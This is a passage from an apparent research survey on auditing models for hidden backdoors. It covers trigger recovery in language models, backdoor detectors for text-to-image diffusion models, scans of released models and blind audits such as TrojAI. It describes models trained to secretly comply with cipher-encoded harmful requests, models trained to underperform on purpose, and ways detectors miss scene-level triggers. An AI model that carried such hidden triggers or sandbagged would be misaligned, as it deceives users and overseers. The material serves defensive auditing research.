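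In a version of the experiment with Qwen3-14B, the adapter correctly described 77% of unseen behaviours of the same general kinds. On AuditBench, a set of 56 models with hidden behaviours, an automated auditor using the Llama adapter succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next best tool. But these scores do not measure how often the adapter named the trigger. Under the grading instructions, a report can count as correct if it identifies the same kind of behaviour, even if the details differ, so "I introduce spelling mistakes" could pass without any mention of when it happens.

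Other tests in the paper suggest that the adapter often gets the condition wrong. Shenoy and colleagues trained nine models to comply with harmful requests written in a cipher and to behave normally otherwise. They used a second language model to summarise the adapter's reports and identified the compliance in 58% of attempts, but the adapter never mentioned the cipher. The researchers find this unsurprising, because the ciphers' names had appeared only in users' messages and the models had never learned to write them. The same explanation could apply to many backdoors, since triggers usually appear in prompts rather than answers.

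The adapter also produced false descriptions of trigger conditions. The UK AI Security Institute had trained two models to underperform deliberately. With the adapter, 33% of their answers described deliberate underperformance, compared with 16% for models that had other hidden behaviours. Many of the answers described a password that the model needed to perform properly, which matched the adapter's training examples but not the actual condition in these models. Shenoy and colleagues report that false descriptions are common in general, especially when they apply the adapter to a model that has none of the behaviours from training.

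These models may already contain some of the information needed for a correct report. Shenoy and colleagues more than doubled the rate of correct descriptions by adding a single vector at one layer of Qwen3-14B. In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) also found that one steering vector could account for most of a model's learned ability to describe its behaviour. However, the ability was specific to each domain, so a model that describes one of its habits accurately may be unreliable about another.

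A separate model can also do the reporting. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer questions about another model's activations, given as input. In one example, the suspect model had learned to hint at the word "tree" without saying it, and the oracle named the word. An auditor could ask an oracle what would make the suspect model change its behaviour, but naming a secret word is more like reporting Goel and colleagues' hidden topic than finding the code.

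The most promising result for trigger recovery in Shenoy and colleagues' paper may be a smaller experiment with yes-or-no questions. After extra training, an adapter classified proposed descriptions of a model's behaviour as correct or incorrect with over 90% accuracy. An auditor could use this to compare descriptions that differ only in the condition, such as "I add errors when asked to fix spelling" and "I add errors when asked to translate", and then check the result by giving the model both kinds of request. The researchers did not test such pairs, but their backdoored models would be suitable because the training data already includes prompts with the wrong trigger, paired with normal answers.

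## Controlled experiments on text-to-image diffusion models

A text-to-image model such as Stable Diffusion takes a written prompt, as a chatbot does, but its hidden behaviour appears in the picture it produces. Someone who asks for a cat in a garden might get a picture of an astronaut. Few researchers have searched these models for text triggers. Most have built filters that check each incoming prompt, which is easier than finding the trigger from the model alone.

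### How a prompt steers the picture

A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step, often over 50 steps, until a picture remains. A text encoder turns each token of the prompt into a vector, and cross-attention layers feed these vectors into the unfinished picture. Every region of the picture produces a query, and every token supplies a key and a value. If the matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold the queries, keys and values, and $d$ is the length of a key, the layer computes

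$$M = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad \text{output} = MV$$

Each row of $M$ shows how much one region draws from each token. Each column, laid out as an image, is one token's attention map. For the prompt "a dog beside a red car", the map for "dog" should be brightest where the dog is forming, and the map for "car" where the car is.

### Triggers hidden in the starting noise

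Early defences for diffusion models did invert triggers, but these triggers were in the noise. An, Chou and colleagues (2023), in *Elijah*, studied models that generate a fixed picture, such as a pink hat, when someone stamps a pattern, such as a white square, on the starting noise. This kind of backdoor has to carry the pattern from one step to the next. Adding the trigger therefore shifts the model's average output in proportion to the trigger, and Elijah looks for a pattern $\tau$ that does this at the first step, $T$:

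$$\min_{\tau}\; \big\lVert\, \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\big[g(\epsilon + \tau,\, T)\big] - \lambda\tau \,\big\rVert$$

Here $\epsilon$ is random noise, $g$ is the model and $\lambda$ is a fixed number. The search needs neither the target picture nor any clean images. Elijah then stamps the recovered pattern on many samples of noise and checks whether the resulting pictures are nearly identical. On 151 clean and 296 backdoored models, its detection accuracy was close to 100%.

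*TERD* (2024) introduced a two-step search that estimates the noise trigger and then refines it. *A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models* (2025) continues this line of work. These methods are the closest equivalents in image generation to Neural Cleanse, which also looks for a fixed pattern that an optimiser can adjust smoothly. They are of little use to an auditor who suspects a text trigger. Guan, Hu and colleagues (2024) note in *UFID* that TERD works only on models that take no prompt. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *T2IShield* that a text-triggered backdoor may leave the starting noise unchanged, in which case the noise contains nothing to invert. They also considered checking every possible trigger token infeasible.

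### Flagging suspicious prompts

T2IShield, UFID and the later NaviT2I all decide whether a given prompt contains a trigger. In the tests, researchers who know the trigger insert it into some of the prompts, and the detector must pick out those prompts. An auditor with a newly downloaded model has no such prompts. The detector would reveal nothing about the backdoor until somebody happened to activate it, and even then it would flag that one prompt without predicting which others would do so. Most of the experiments on diffusion models therefore test a weaker capability than those on image classifiers and language models.

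T2IShield looks for attention maps that resemble one another. If a trigger forces the model to draw a particular picture, the trigger has to override the other words, and their maps take on a similar shape. One version, T2IShield-FTT, measures how much the maps differ from their average:

$$F = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} \big\lVert M^{(i)} - \bar{M} \big\rVert$$

$L$ is the number of tokens, $M^{(i)}$ is the map for token $i$, averaged over the steps, and $\bar{M}$ is the mean of the maps. A value below 2.5 counts as suspicious. The other version, T2IShield-CDA, computes how the maps vary together and gives the result to a simple classifier trained on known clean and triggered prompts. On word and character triggers absent from the training set, the first version had an average F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 86.5%, and T2IShield-CDA had 88.9%.

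UFID uses only the pictures the model generates. It appends unrelated phrases, such as "Iron Man" or "Kitchen Dish Washer", to copies of the prompt and measures how similar the resulting pictures are. If the prompt contains a trigger, the pictures should keep showing the backdoor's target instead of varying as they would for an ordinary prompt. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that the method works less well when the backdoor's target pictures are as varied as normal ones.

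Zhai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Input-level Backdoor Defense on Text-to-Image Synthesis via Neuron Activation Variation*, developed NaviT2I, which measures the effect of each word inside the model. It blanks out one word at a time, ignoring words such as "the", and records how much the model's activations change in the first denoising step. To allow for the word's ordinary importance, it divides this change by the change in the encoded prompt. If $V_k$ is the result for word $k$, the prompt's score is

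$$S = \frac{\max_k V_k}{\text{mean}(V')}$$

where $V'$ leaves out the values in the top quarter. A high score means that one word has far more influence than the others.

Across eight attacks with fixed triggers, NaviT2I averaged a ROC-AUC of 0.96, compared with 0.66 and 0.78 for the two versions of T2IShield and 0.69 for UFID. Zhai and colleagues attribute the gap to the older methods' assumption that the trigger dominates the whole picture. This is true when the backdoor replaces the entire image, but many backdoors change only the style, a small patch or one object. On most of those, T2IShield and UFID did little better than guessing.

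The team also tried to test a style trigger, using prompts rewritten in the language of the Bible. The backdoor was weak, activating on 28.5% of triggered prompts and 16.3% of ordinary ones, so they did not report a detection score. They suggest that cross-attention may be too simple to pick up style, but one failed attempt is weak evidence for this. The experiment also doesn't show how well NaviT2I would detect a style trigger that worked.

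### When the trigger is a described scene

*Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, by Chen, Jiang and colleagues, provides the main test of these detectors on a conceptual trigger. The trigger is a scene with a particular subject, action, object and setting, such as a cat chasing a butterfly in a yard. In one example, a prompt describing that scene produces an image of an astronaut riding a horse on Mars. The backdoor worked on all 100 new paraphrases in the paper's main experiment.

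The table shows the share of prompts that each detector flagged. VillanDiffusion and EvilEdit are older attacks with fixed words as triggers.

| Backdoor | NaviT2I | UFID | T2IShield-FTT | T2IShield-CDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean model) | 9.76% | 18.65% | 11.41% | 5.39% |
| Word trigger, VillanDiffusion | 99.0% | 85.76% | 96.7% | 68.51% |
| Word trigger, EvilEdit | 22.19% | 37.0% | 35.2% | 10.8% |
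| Scene trigger, target with several objects | 12.0% | 20.05% | 25.8% | 2.0% |
| Scene trigger, target with one object | 34.0% | 15.7% | 100% | 98.0% |

For the scene trigger with several objects in the target picture, three of the four rates are within four percentage points of the rate on a clean model. T2IShield-FTT did slightly better, though its rate ranged from 12% to 36% across random seeds. Compared with the VillanDiffusion row, these results make it look as if the detectors failed because the trigger was a concept.

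The last row contradicts that explanation for T2IShield. The trigger was still a scene, but the target picture contained a single object, and T2IShield flagged nearly every triggered prompt. T2IShield measures the trace the output leaves in the attention maps. One dominant object makes the maps alike, while several objects spread the attention out. Its detection rate therefore depends heavily on what the backdoor makes the model draw, and neither the 2% nor the 98% measures how easy it is to find a concept trigger.

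The 98% and 100% detection rates also came with many false alarms. Chen and colleagues report overall accuracies of 88.0% for T2IShield-CDA and 80.4% for T2IShield-FTT in this test. If half of the prompts were clean, as in their other accuracy tests, the two versions wrongly flagged about 22% and 39% of the clean prompts. Their accuracies were still much higher than with several objects in the target, when they were 48.5% and 57.0%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

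The same paper also tested NaviT2I on the attack from *Trigger without Trace* (2025), which uses sentence structure as its trigger. NaviT2I flagged 83% of the triggered prompts, but its accuracy was only 49.5% on a test set where half the prompts were clean, so it must have flagged about 84% of the clean prompts too. The high detection rate is therefore not evidence that NaviT2I recognises sentence structure.

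EvilEdit shows that a backdoor triggered by a fixed phrase can also escape these detectors. The trigger is a phrase such as "beautiful cat", and the backdoor changes one object in the picture. All four detectors were between 45% and 56% accurate on it, about the same as on the scene trigger.

NaviT2I and UFID still did poorly when the scene trigger had a single-object target, so the form of the trigger may matter more for them. The way NaviT2I calculates its score may explain its result. In an invented example, a six-word prompt contains a one-word trigger, and blanking out each word in turn gives values of 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 4.2. The mean without the top quarter is 1.0, and dividing the largest value by it gives a score of 4.2. "The cat in the yard chased a butterfly" has four words that NaviT2I would test, and blanking out any of them could disable the backdoor. If their values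 were 2.6, 2.8, 3.0 and 3.2, every word would have a large effect, but the score would be only 1.1 because no word stands out. Checking the individual values from the experiment would show whether they follow this pattern.

UFID may fail because the phrases it adds to a prompt change the scene described. Adding "Kitchen Dish Washer" leaves a trigger word intact, but it could move the prompt's meaning far enough from a cat in a yard to switch the backdoor off. UFID would then get a mixture of astronauts and cats, which looks more varied than the results of a normal prompt. This would fit UFID's accuracy of 39.5%, worse than guessing, on the scene trigger with several objects in the target.

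### How much of the scene a search has to guess

Chen and colleagues also measured false trigger rates on prompts that described only part of the scene. These rates give a rough idea of how close a search prompt would have to be to the full scene to trigger the hidden behaviour. The table shows them for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the larger SDXL.

| Prompt | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|
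| Subject missing (no cat) | 7.0% | 37.8% |
| Action missing (no chase) | 14.5% | 13.4% |
| Object missing (no butterfly) | 3.0% | 0.0% |
| Setting missing (no yard) | 17.8% | 30.0% |
| Two elements missing | 0.0% | 2.0% |
| Three elements missing | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Similar scene, such as a dog chasing the butterfly | 6.2% | 8.0% |
| Unrelated prompt | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Changing the trigger's wording weakens the backdoor much less than changing its content. "Kitty" works as well as "cat", but replacing the cat with a dog usually stops the backdoor from activating. The two models also learned different boundaries for the same planted scene. A prompt describing a butterfly flying off through the yard, with no cat, activated the backdoor more than a third of the time in SDXL but rarely in Stable Diffusion 1.5.

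Similarity in meaning only partly explains these boundaries. On a standard measure of text similarity, paraphrases that activated the backdoor scored as low as 0.65, while prompts without the action averaged 0.76 on Stable Diffusion 1.5 but activated it only 14.5% of the time. An auditor who described the trigger as "anything similar enough to this sentence" would therefore be wrong about many prompts.

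The trigger was narrow because training included a step meant to restrict it. Without that step, the models reacted to 78% and 81% of incomplete prompts, much as the Biden trigger in language models spread to other politicians. A less careful attacker might leave a trigger concept that is far easier to find.

Even the narrow version makes a search somewhat easier. Suppose an auditor has lists of 100 subjects, 100 actions, 100 objects and 100 settings, and the trigger uses one entry from each. These lists produce 100 million complete scenes but only one million combinations without a setting. If each prompt for the correct combination has an independent 17.8% chance of activating the backdoor on Stable Diffusion 1.5, ten differently worded prompts have about an 86% chance of activating it at least once. Trying ten prompts for every combination would take ten million pictures, compared with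 100 million to try every complete scene once.

Generating ten million pictures would still take 100 graphics cards about nine days, at about 7.4 seconds per picture, roughly what Zhai and colleagues measured on one such card. The auditor might save time by stopping the generation of each picture early, because Zhai and colleagues found that the first few steps largely determine whether a backdoor activates. The auditor would also need a program to recognise when a picture did not match its prompt.

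The auditor could not build up the scene one concept at a time, because prompts with only two of the four elements almost never activated the backdoor. In Qin and colleagues' fruit and snow-sports model, snow alone moved the model partway towards its hidden reply, which helped their search. A similar partial shift could happen inside an image generator, but it would not show up in these false trigger rates, which include only completed activations.

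For a scene trigger, finding the first prompt that works is much harder than recovering the rest of the trigger from it. An auditor who has one such prompt can remove each of the four elements in turn and try 20 wordings each time, which takes only 80 pictures. The success rate would fall sharply every time, showing that all four elements matter. Replacing the cat with a dog or the butterfly with a bird would then help map the trigger's boundary.

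### Tools that name the trigger

Several defences try to identify the trigger as well as flag the prompt, but they all start from a prompt that contains it. T2IShield splits a suspicious prompt in half, generates a picture from each half, and keeps the half that reproduces the original picture. It repeats this until one token remains. The method had an F1 score of 86.4% on one-token triggers, but it is badly suited to triggers that are scenes. If it split "The cat in the yard chased a butterfly" after "yard", each half would lack two elements of the scene, so neither would be likely to activate the backdoor. T2IShield would then wrongly dismiss the prompt as a false alarm.

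*Fine-Grained Prompt Screening* (Xu et al., 2025) looks for words that disturb the attention given to the objects in a prompt, instead of relying on changes to the whole image. This should help with backdoors that change one object, but the method still outputs a word from the prompt.

NDDL, introduced in *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), is the most accurate of these tools. It trains a small network on clean prompts to predict how a picture's attention maps, noise and internal representation normally change from one step to the next. It flags a prompt as suspicious if the actual changes differ too much from the prediction. To find the trigger, NDDL replaces each word with several words that carry little meaning and checks which replacements make the process look normal again.

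NDDL classified between 96.8% and 99% of prompts correctly in tests on five attacks. It marked every trigger token in 98.8% of prompts with a one-token trigger, and in 89.2% of prompts where the trigger was the sentence "I like this photo." Li and colleagues call this "exact trigger recovery", though NDDL is picking out trigger words in prompts that already contain them. All the triggers were fixed words, characters or sentences.

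The comparison with older tools also depends on the set-up. In Li and colleagues' tests, T2IShield classified 85% of prompts correctly for EvilEdit's "beautiful cat" trigger. Zhai and colleagues, who used different prompts and an earlier version of Stable Diffusion, reported 49% and 51% for T2IShield's two versions on the same trigger. NDDL's margin over the other tools may change just as much in a different set-up.

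On a scene trigger, NDDL's replacement test might mark "cat", "chased", "butterfly" and "yard", because changing any of them could restore normal behaviour. That would help, but the auditor would still have to discover that "kitty" works and "dog" mostly does not. The prompt would also have to look abnormal first, and a backdoor that draws an ordinary picture of several objects might not disturb the process enough for that.

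Other defences don't need to identify the trigger. *PEPPER* (2025) changes the meaning of each prompt substantially, though the picture should look similar. It also adds harmless details, because backdoors tend to weaken in long prompts. A large enough change in meaning could also stop a prompt from activating a scene trigger, but the size of the change is limited because the picture must still resemble the user's cat, butterfly and yard.

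*BlackMirror* (2026) compares the generated picture with the instructions in the prompt. Its example triggers are words such as "kitty" and "latte", but the comparison does not depend on the trigger's form, so it could also work when the trigger is a concept, for example by flagging an astronaut that appears in place of a cat. It would be less likely to flag a biased picture that still matched the prompt, such as an unflattering portrait of a named politician.

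No published tool appears to identify a trigger concept from a text-to-image model alone. *Scaling Exposes the Trigger* (2026) cites the large number of possible triggers as one obstacle to defences that do not examine prompts individually. A mismatch check like BlackMirror's could provide the missing feedback for a search over subjects, actions, objects and settings. Chen and colleagues' five pairs of scenes and target pictures would be a suitable first test. Success would be measured by how well the auditor predicts which new prompts activate the backdoor.

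## Scans of released models, where nobody knows the answer

In most of the experiments so far, researchers planted the backdoors themselves, so they could check each verdict against a known answer. They have no such answer when they scan a model that someone else has published. The scanner may flag a clean model or miss a backdoor, and researchers can't tell when it has. They therefore can't calculate a detection rate or false alarm rate from the scan.

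Finding an input that reliably changes a model's output does not settle whether someone planted a trigger either. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) searched 56 downloaded models and found 315 natural triggers, with at least one in every model. In one sentiment classifier, inserting the word "tomatoes" flipped the predicted sentiment of 90% of the test reviews. Many of the models came from well-known sources such as the official website of the machine-learning library PyTorch, and the researchers took all 56 to be normally trained. If an anonymous account had published the same classifier, someone who found "tomatoes" might well have reported a planted trigger.

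Tao and colleagues point out that an attacker can exploit both natural and planted triggers, but the difference affects what a user should do next. Liu and colleagues argued when they introduced EX-RAY that nobody should use a model with a planted backdoor, but that natural triggers are inevitable and users can take precautions against them.

### One suspicious model out of 49

The CLIBE team scanned 49 text models from Hugging Face, a site where anyone can publish a model, each with more than 100 downloads a month. CLIBE makes a small change to a model's weights, tests how evenly the change affects new texts, and flags the model if the resulting entropy is below 2. Three models were flagged, two at around 1.9 and one at 1.1. For comparison, a toxicity classifier in which the team had planted a style backdoor scored 1.11, and a clean one scored 2.89.

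Three flags are no more than one might expect from false alarms. In the controlled tests, CLIBE wrongly flagged between 0 and 7.5% of clean models, depending on the task and model family. At a 5% rate, scanning 49 clean models would produce two or three false flags on average.

The team therefore gave the three models texts containing the style, syntax and perplexity triggers from the earlier experiments. The two models at 1.9 misclassified very few of them. The third, a BERT classifier for toxic comments, misclassified 96% of the texts with a perplexity trigger, which adds a machine-written passage to the original text. As of April 2024, people had downloaded this model more than 190,000 times in one month.

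Two quite different tests agree, which makes a backdoor more plausible, but the 96% could have an innocent cause. A long, mild continuation might dilute an insult enough for a poorly trained classifier to accept the whole comment. To check this, an auditor could add human-written passages of the same length to the comments and run the machine-written versions through other toxicity classifiers. If this model alone failed, and only on machine-written passages, a backdoor would be much more likely.

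*CLIBE* presents the backdoor as a hypothesis. The team sent its evidence to Hugging Face, which thanked them and recommended discussing the model on its forum, but neither confirmed nor rejected the finding. The other two flagged models are also unresolved, because a classifier that reacts to a topic could pass all three trigger tests.

Following up on flagged models is a bigger obstacle than computing time. CLIBE takes about six to 13 minutes to scan a classifier on one graphics card. Hugging Face hosted more than 800,000 models at the time, so if CLIBE could scan them all and wrongly flagged 5%, people would have to investigate about 40,000 false alarms.

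### Looking for answers that never vary

Min, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *Propaganda via AI?*, scanned chat models for semantic triggers. Their tool, RAVEN, needs only a model's answers, so it works on models whose weights are secret. It is based on the assumption that a model with a topic backdoor will keep giving the same slanted answer when the topic comes up, while other models answer differently.

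In the first version of the paper, from April 2025, the team chose 12 sensitive topics: climate change, vaccination, feminism, atheism, Tesla, Amazon, McDonald's, AI, social media, immigration policy, government surveillance and an unnamed public figure. They paired each topic with three perspectives. For vaccination, these were support, scepticism and uncertainty. With ten questions for each of the 36 pairs, they had 360 prompts.

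They ran every prompt six times on each of five models: GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and a 7B model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. GPT-4o-mini then grouped each set of six answers by meaning, placing two answers in the same group if each implied the other.

RAVEN measures how varied the answers are with semantic entropy. If $p_c$ is the share of answers in group $c$, then

$$SE = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

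Suppose a model's six answers fall into four groups of sizes 2, 2, 1 and 1. The entropy of this split is 1.33. It would be 0.45 if five answers agreed and one differed, and 0 if all six agreed. RAVEN treats an entropy of 0.3 or less as suspiciously uniform, so with six answers only a unanimous set qualifies.

Uniform answers alone are not enough, because every model might agree that vaccines prevent measles. RAVEN therefore compares one answer from each model's largest group and calculates a suspicion score:

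$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}C + \tfrac{1}{2}D$$

Here $C$ is high when a model's own answers are uniform, and $D$ is high when they conflict with other models' answers. Both run from 0 to 1, and the paper reports $S$ on a scale from 0 to 100. Only unanimous answers qualify, so $C$ is at its maximum for every flagged model. This guarantees half of the maximum score, and the scores of flagged cases differ only in how much the other models disagree.

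RAVEN found anomalies in nine of the 12 topics, with none for Amazon, McDonald's or AI. Twelve of the 1,800 combinations of model and prompt scored 85 or more. Three of these were GPT-4o on prompts about moderate positions on climate change, with scores of 100, 96.2 and 90. GPT-4o answered every time that a cautious, middle-ground climate policy would undermine the urgency of scientific warnings, while other models discussed trade-offs. Mistral 7B scored 100 for stating that no valid philosophical argument supports uncertainty about vaccines, and 92.5 for consistently praising Tesla's handling of safety problems with Autopilot.

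### How RAVEN scored on planted backdoors

The team also tested RAVEN on four models with a known backdoor. They fine-tuned each model on 100 questions about the unnamed public figure, paired with negative answers, and 100 question-and-answer pairs on other subjects. Another language model then rated the models' answers to new questions on a scale from 1 (negative) to 5 (positive).

| Model | Average rating, public figure | Average rating, other subjects | Negative answers about the figure | Average suspicion score | Questions flagged |
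|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 2.0 | 3.8 | 88% | 91.7 | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.2 | 3.6 | 81% | 87.5 | 71.4% |
| Llama 2 7B | 2.3 | 3.5 | 77% | 86.5 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 7B | 2.4 | 3.4 | 73% | 86.6 | 83.3% |

RAVEN detected the slant in all four models, but the test was easier because the probes were about the public figure, so the auditor already had the trigger. Min and colleagues also don't report a false alarm rate, which would require running the same probes on clean models and counting the flags.

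One result from the main scan suggests that false alarms could be a serious problem. Llama 3.1 8B without the backdoor scored 85 on one question about the same public figure, almost as high as the backdoored Llama 2's average. An auditor therefore can't tell from a score in the mid-80s whether somebody planted the slant.

### Backdoors or ordinary trained positions

Min and colleagues take their results as evidence that released models contain semantic backdoors. They argue that a bias found in every model probably comes from training data the models share, whereas a firm position that appears in only one model needs another explanation. They also report that GPT-4o consistently responded negatively to balanced positions on climate change across related prompts, as one would expect if a concept triggered the response.

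Their definition of a backdoor makes this conclusion easier to reach. It requires only that some condition on the prompt makes a certain kind of answer much more likely, and it explicitly includes accidental biases. A chatbot that recommends a doctor whenever someone mentions chest pain would arguably qualify. If "backdoor" means a hidden behaviour that somebody planted, the scan provides much weaker evidence.

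An ordinary trained position explains GPT-4o's climate answers at least as well as a hidden trigger does. Its developers train it to follow scientific consensus, and a model that has learned to stress the urgency of climate change may do so too rigidly when asked about moderate policies. The other four models were probably much smaller than GPT-4o, so disagreement with them could reflect differences in ability or training style. If four models shared a factual error and the fifth consistently gave the right answer, RAVEN would give the correct model the maximum score.

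The climate result was also inconsistent across prompts. Only three of GPT-4o's 30 climate prompts scored 85 or more, while RAVEN flagged 71% to 100% of the questions put to the models with a planted slant. Different cut-offs may explain part of that gap, but a backdoor triggered by a topic should affect most questions on that topic.

Language models often give uniform answers even without a backdoor. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) reports an average similarity of 0.857 between one model's repeated answers, compared with 0.657 between different people's answers to the same prompts. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) dispute earlier evidence that models are unusually homogeneous, arguing that much of the measured similarity comes from answering the same prompt. Whether the similarity comes from the model or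 the prompt, six matching answers are only weak evidence of a backdoor.

RAVEN also doesn't discover triggers, because the auditor supplies the candidate concepts. It can report that a model behaves oddly on one of 12 topics, but Min and colleagues acknowledge that it can miss concepts outside that list. For example, it would not flag a model that insults anyone who mentions fruit. Even for a listed topic, the scan doesn't establish exactly which inputs trigger the behavior. An auditor who was suspicious of GPT-4o's climate answers would still have to test moderate positions on other subjects, such as taxation, to learn whether the behavior depends on climate change at all.

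### When the topic really does change the behaviour

Chinese models provide much stronger evidence of topic-dependent behaviour. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) tested 19 models on 50 factually grounded claims critical of China's government. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of requests involving benign claims but only 18% of requests involving the critical claims. For ten of the models, compliance fell by less than 10 percentage points.

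The condition can also be narrower than a topic. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) found that, of eight models that answered sensitive questions about China factually in English, six refused or steered the answer when asked in Chinese. A scan that used only English prompts would miss this.

These behaviours are probably deliberate, but they are hardly secret. Chinese law requires AI services to follow "core socialist values", and journalists reported on DeepSeek's political caution soon after it released its R1 model. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports a more puzzling case. The security company asked DeepSeek-R1 to write code, changing only the description of the organisation it was for. The model wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time with no such description, and 27.2% of the time when the code was for an industrial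 control system in Tibet.

CrowdStrike tested 121 descriptions, so about six would look significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold. But mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a banned spiritual movement, all made the code significantly less secure, which suggests a political cause more than chance. The company could not establish the cause and thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained the model to write insecure code. It suggested that training on political values might have taught the model to associate these groups with negative behaviour in general. An auditor who saw only the model's outputs could not distinguish such an accident from a weak planted backdoor.

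Whether a model's answers look unusual also depends on the models used for comparison. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1's answers on Chinese political topics differed consistently from those of mostly Western models, while its answers on American politics did not. The paper notes that comparing R1 with Eastern models could give different results. The version of R1 hosted by Amazon's cloud service did not stand out on the Chinese topics, so an auditor has to test the exact version people will use.

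### Hiring decisions that depend on the applicant's group

Researchers can measure a conditional behaviour without knowing whether anyone planted it. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, asked language models whether to interview job applicants. They gave the models pairs of résumés that differed only in signals of race or gender, such as names and pronouns, so any consistent difference in the decisions had to come from those signals.

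In simple tests, instructions against discrimination almost eliminated the bias. It returned when the researchers added realistic details such as a company's name, location and culture, or told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. For Mistral Small 24B, the difference in interview rates rose from 2 percentage points to 11 in favour of Black applicants. Across the models and settings, differences reached 12 points and always favoured Black and female candidates.

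The condition is semantic, because quite different signals activate it. Several models also favoured applicants affiliated with Howard University or Morehouse College, both historically Black institutions, over those affiliated with Georgetown or Emory. The bias often required both the group signal and a realistic hiring context, so a test that varied only the name in a bare prompt would have found almost nothing.

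The bias did not appear in the models' written explanations of their decisions. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed on 63 résumés when only the group signal changed, and its written reasoning never mentioned race or gender. The researchers also found directions in the open models' activations that represented race and gender. Neutralising these directions reduced the bias to below 2.5 points, which is further evidence that the models were responding to the applicant's group.

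Paired tests work without a known answer, as an invented example shows. An auditor gives a model 100 pairs of résumés that differ only in the applicant's group, A or B. The model's decisions differ within 14 pairs, favouring group A in 13 and group B in one, so the groups' interview rates differ by 12 percentage points. If the group made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in 550. The test shows that the group affects the decision, whatever the cause.

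RAVEN would probably have missed this bias even if its list had included hiring. A 12-point difference in interview rates can arise without unanimous answers to any prompt. All the models also leaned in the same direction, which RAVEN would treat as a general bias rather than a reason to flag one model.

### Where the candidate concepts come from

Karvonen and Marks knew to test race and gender because researchers had long studied discrimination in hiring. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) automates the choice of concepts. A language model reads 30 sample applications and proposes features that might affect the decision. It then edits other applications to add or remove each feature, and a statistical test checks whether the edits change decisions more often in one direction than the other. The test's threshold becomes stricter as the number of proposed features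 grows, to limit false alarms.

The researchers tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions. They found the known race and gender biases again, along with some that earlier work on the same hiring data had not covered. Gemma 3 27B, for example, approved loans 4.4 percentage points more often when the application had a formal tone. They tested tone by having the language model rewrite the applications.

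To test the method against known biases, Arcuschin and colleagues secretly instructed one model to favour or disfavour applicants with certain features. The method detected 34 of the 40 hidden biases and correctly identified the direction of each of those. These biases came from instructions in the prompt rather than training, so the result may not carry over to planted backdoors. The method also can't find a feature that isn't proposed, and the language model is less likely to propose one that is absent from the sample applications.

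An auditor with access to the weights can look for candidates inside the model instead. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, trained a single dictionary of features on the activations of two different models and reserved some features for each model alone. Without starting from a list of concepts, they found a feature in Qwen3-8B for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party and one in Llama 3.1 8B for American exceptionalism. Strengthening or suppressing the Qwen feature changed whether the model censored its answers on topics that are sensitive in China.

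This method can suggest concepts that an auditor would not have thought of, but someone still has to pick the important ones out of thousands of features. In a synthetic test with a known answer, it recovered more of the features unique to one model than earlier versions did, but usually with more false positives. Jiralerspong and Bricken had no known answer for the real models, so they relied on indirect measures. An auditor could test each suspicious feature with pairs of prompts that differ only in the concept it represents.

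## Blind audits and what they imply for checking a model

In a blind audit, one group plants a hidden behaviour and another group searches for it without knowing what it is. Unlike a scan of released models, a blind audit can produce a detection rate. It also stops researchers from tuning a tool to find backdoors they already know about. Most blind audits have used fixed triggers, but a few have also used concepts as triggers.

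### The TrojAI rounds

The largest series of blind tests was TrojAI, the US government programme that supplied models for several of the earlier experiments. In each round, as described in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), research teams used example models to build detectors. They sent the detectors to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which ran them on models the teams never saw. For each model, the detector had to give the probability of a backdoor. The organisers trained more than 19,000 models in total, about half with backdoors.

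The image triggers were coloured polygons and photo filters. Some polygons worked only on one class of object, in one part of the picture or in one colour. To make the models learn these conditions exactly, the organisers also trained them on correctly labelled pictures where a polygon appeared but its condition wasn't met.

Every text trigger was a specific word or short phrase. Reese and colleagues note that the programme never included a text trigger that changes a whole passage, as a filter changes a whole picture. In a later round, the hidden behaviour was less fixed than the trigger. When an exact word or phrase appeared, the model answered the user's question and then advertised an invented product, often one related to the question.

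The triggers most like situations were in simulated worlds. In one, agents had to cross a grid without stepping on lava, and the trigger was five lava squares in a cross, a pattern that could also appear by chance. Trigger inversion perfectly separated the backdoored agents from the clean ones in that round. In another world, a wheeled robot changed its goal when other moving objects flanked or followed it. This trigger is much closer to a concept, but the programme's summary of trigger-inversion results does not include the round that used it.

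On fixed triggers, the best inversion team had a ROC-AUC of 0.90 to 0.92 in the four early image rounds and 0.92 to 0.94 in the five text rounds. Two teams reached 1.00 in the first round on large language models, but that round had only 12 test models and its backdoors were unusually easy to expose. One model, whose trigger was "mercury laboratory thermometer", would complete the phrase after seeing only "mercury".

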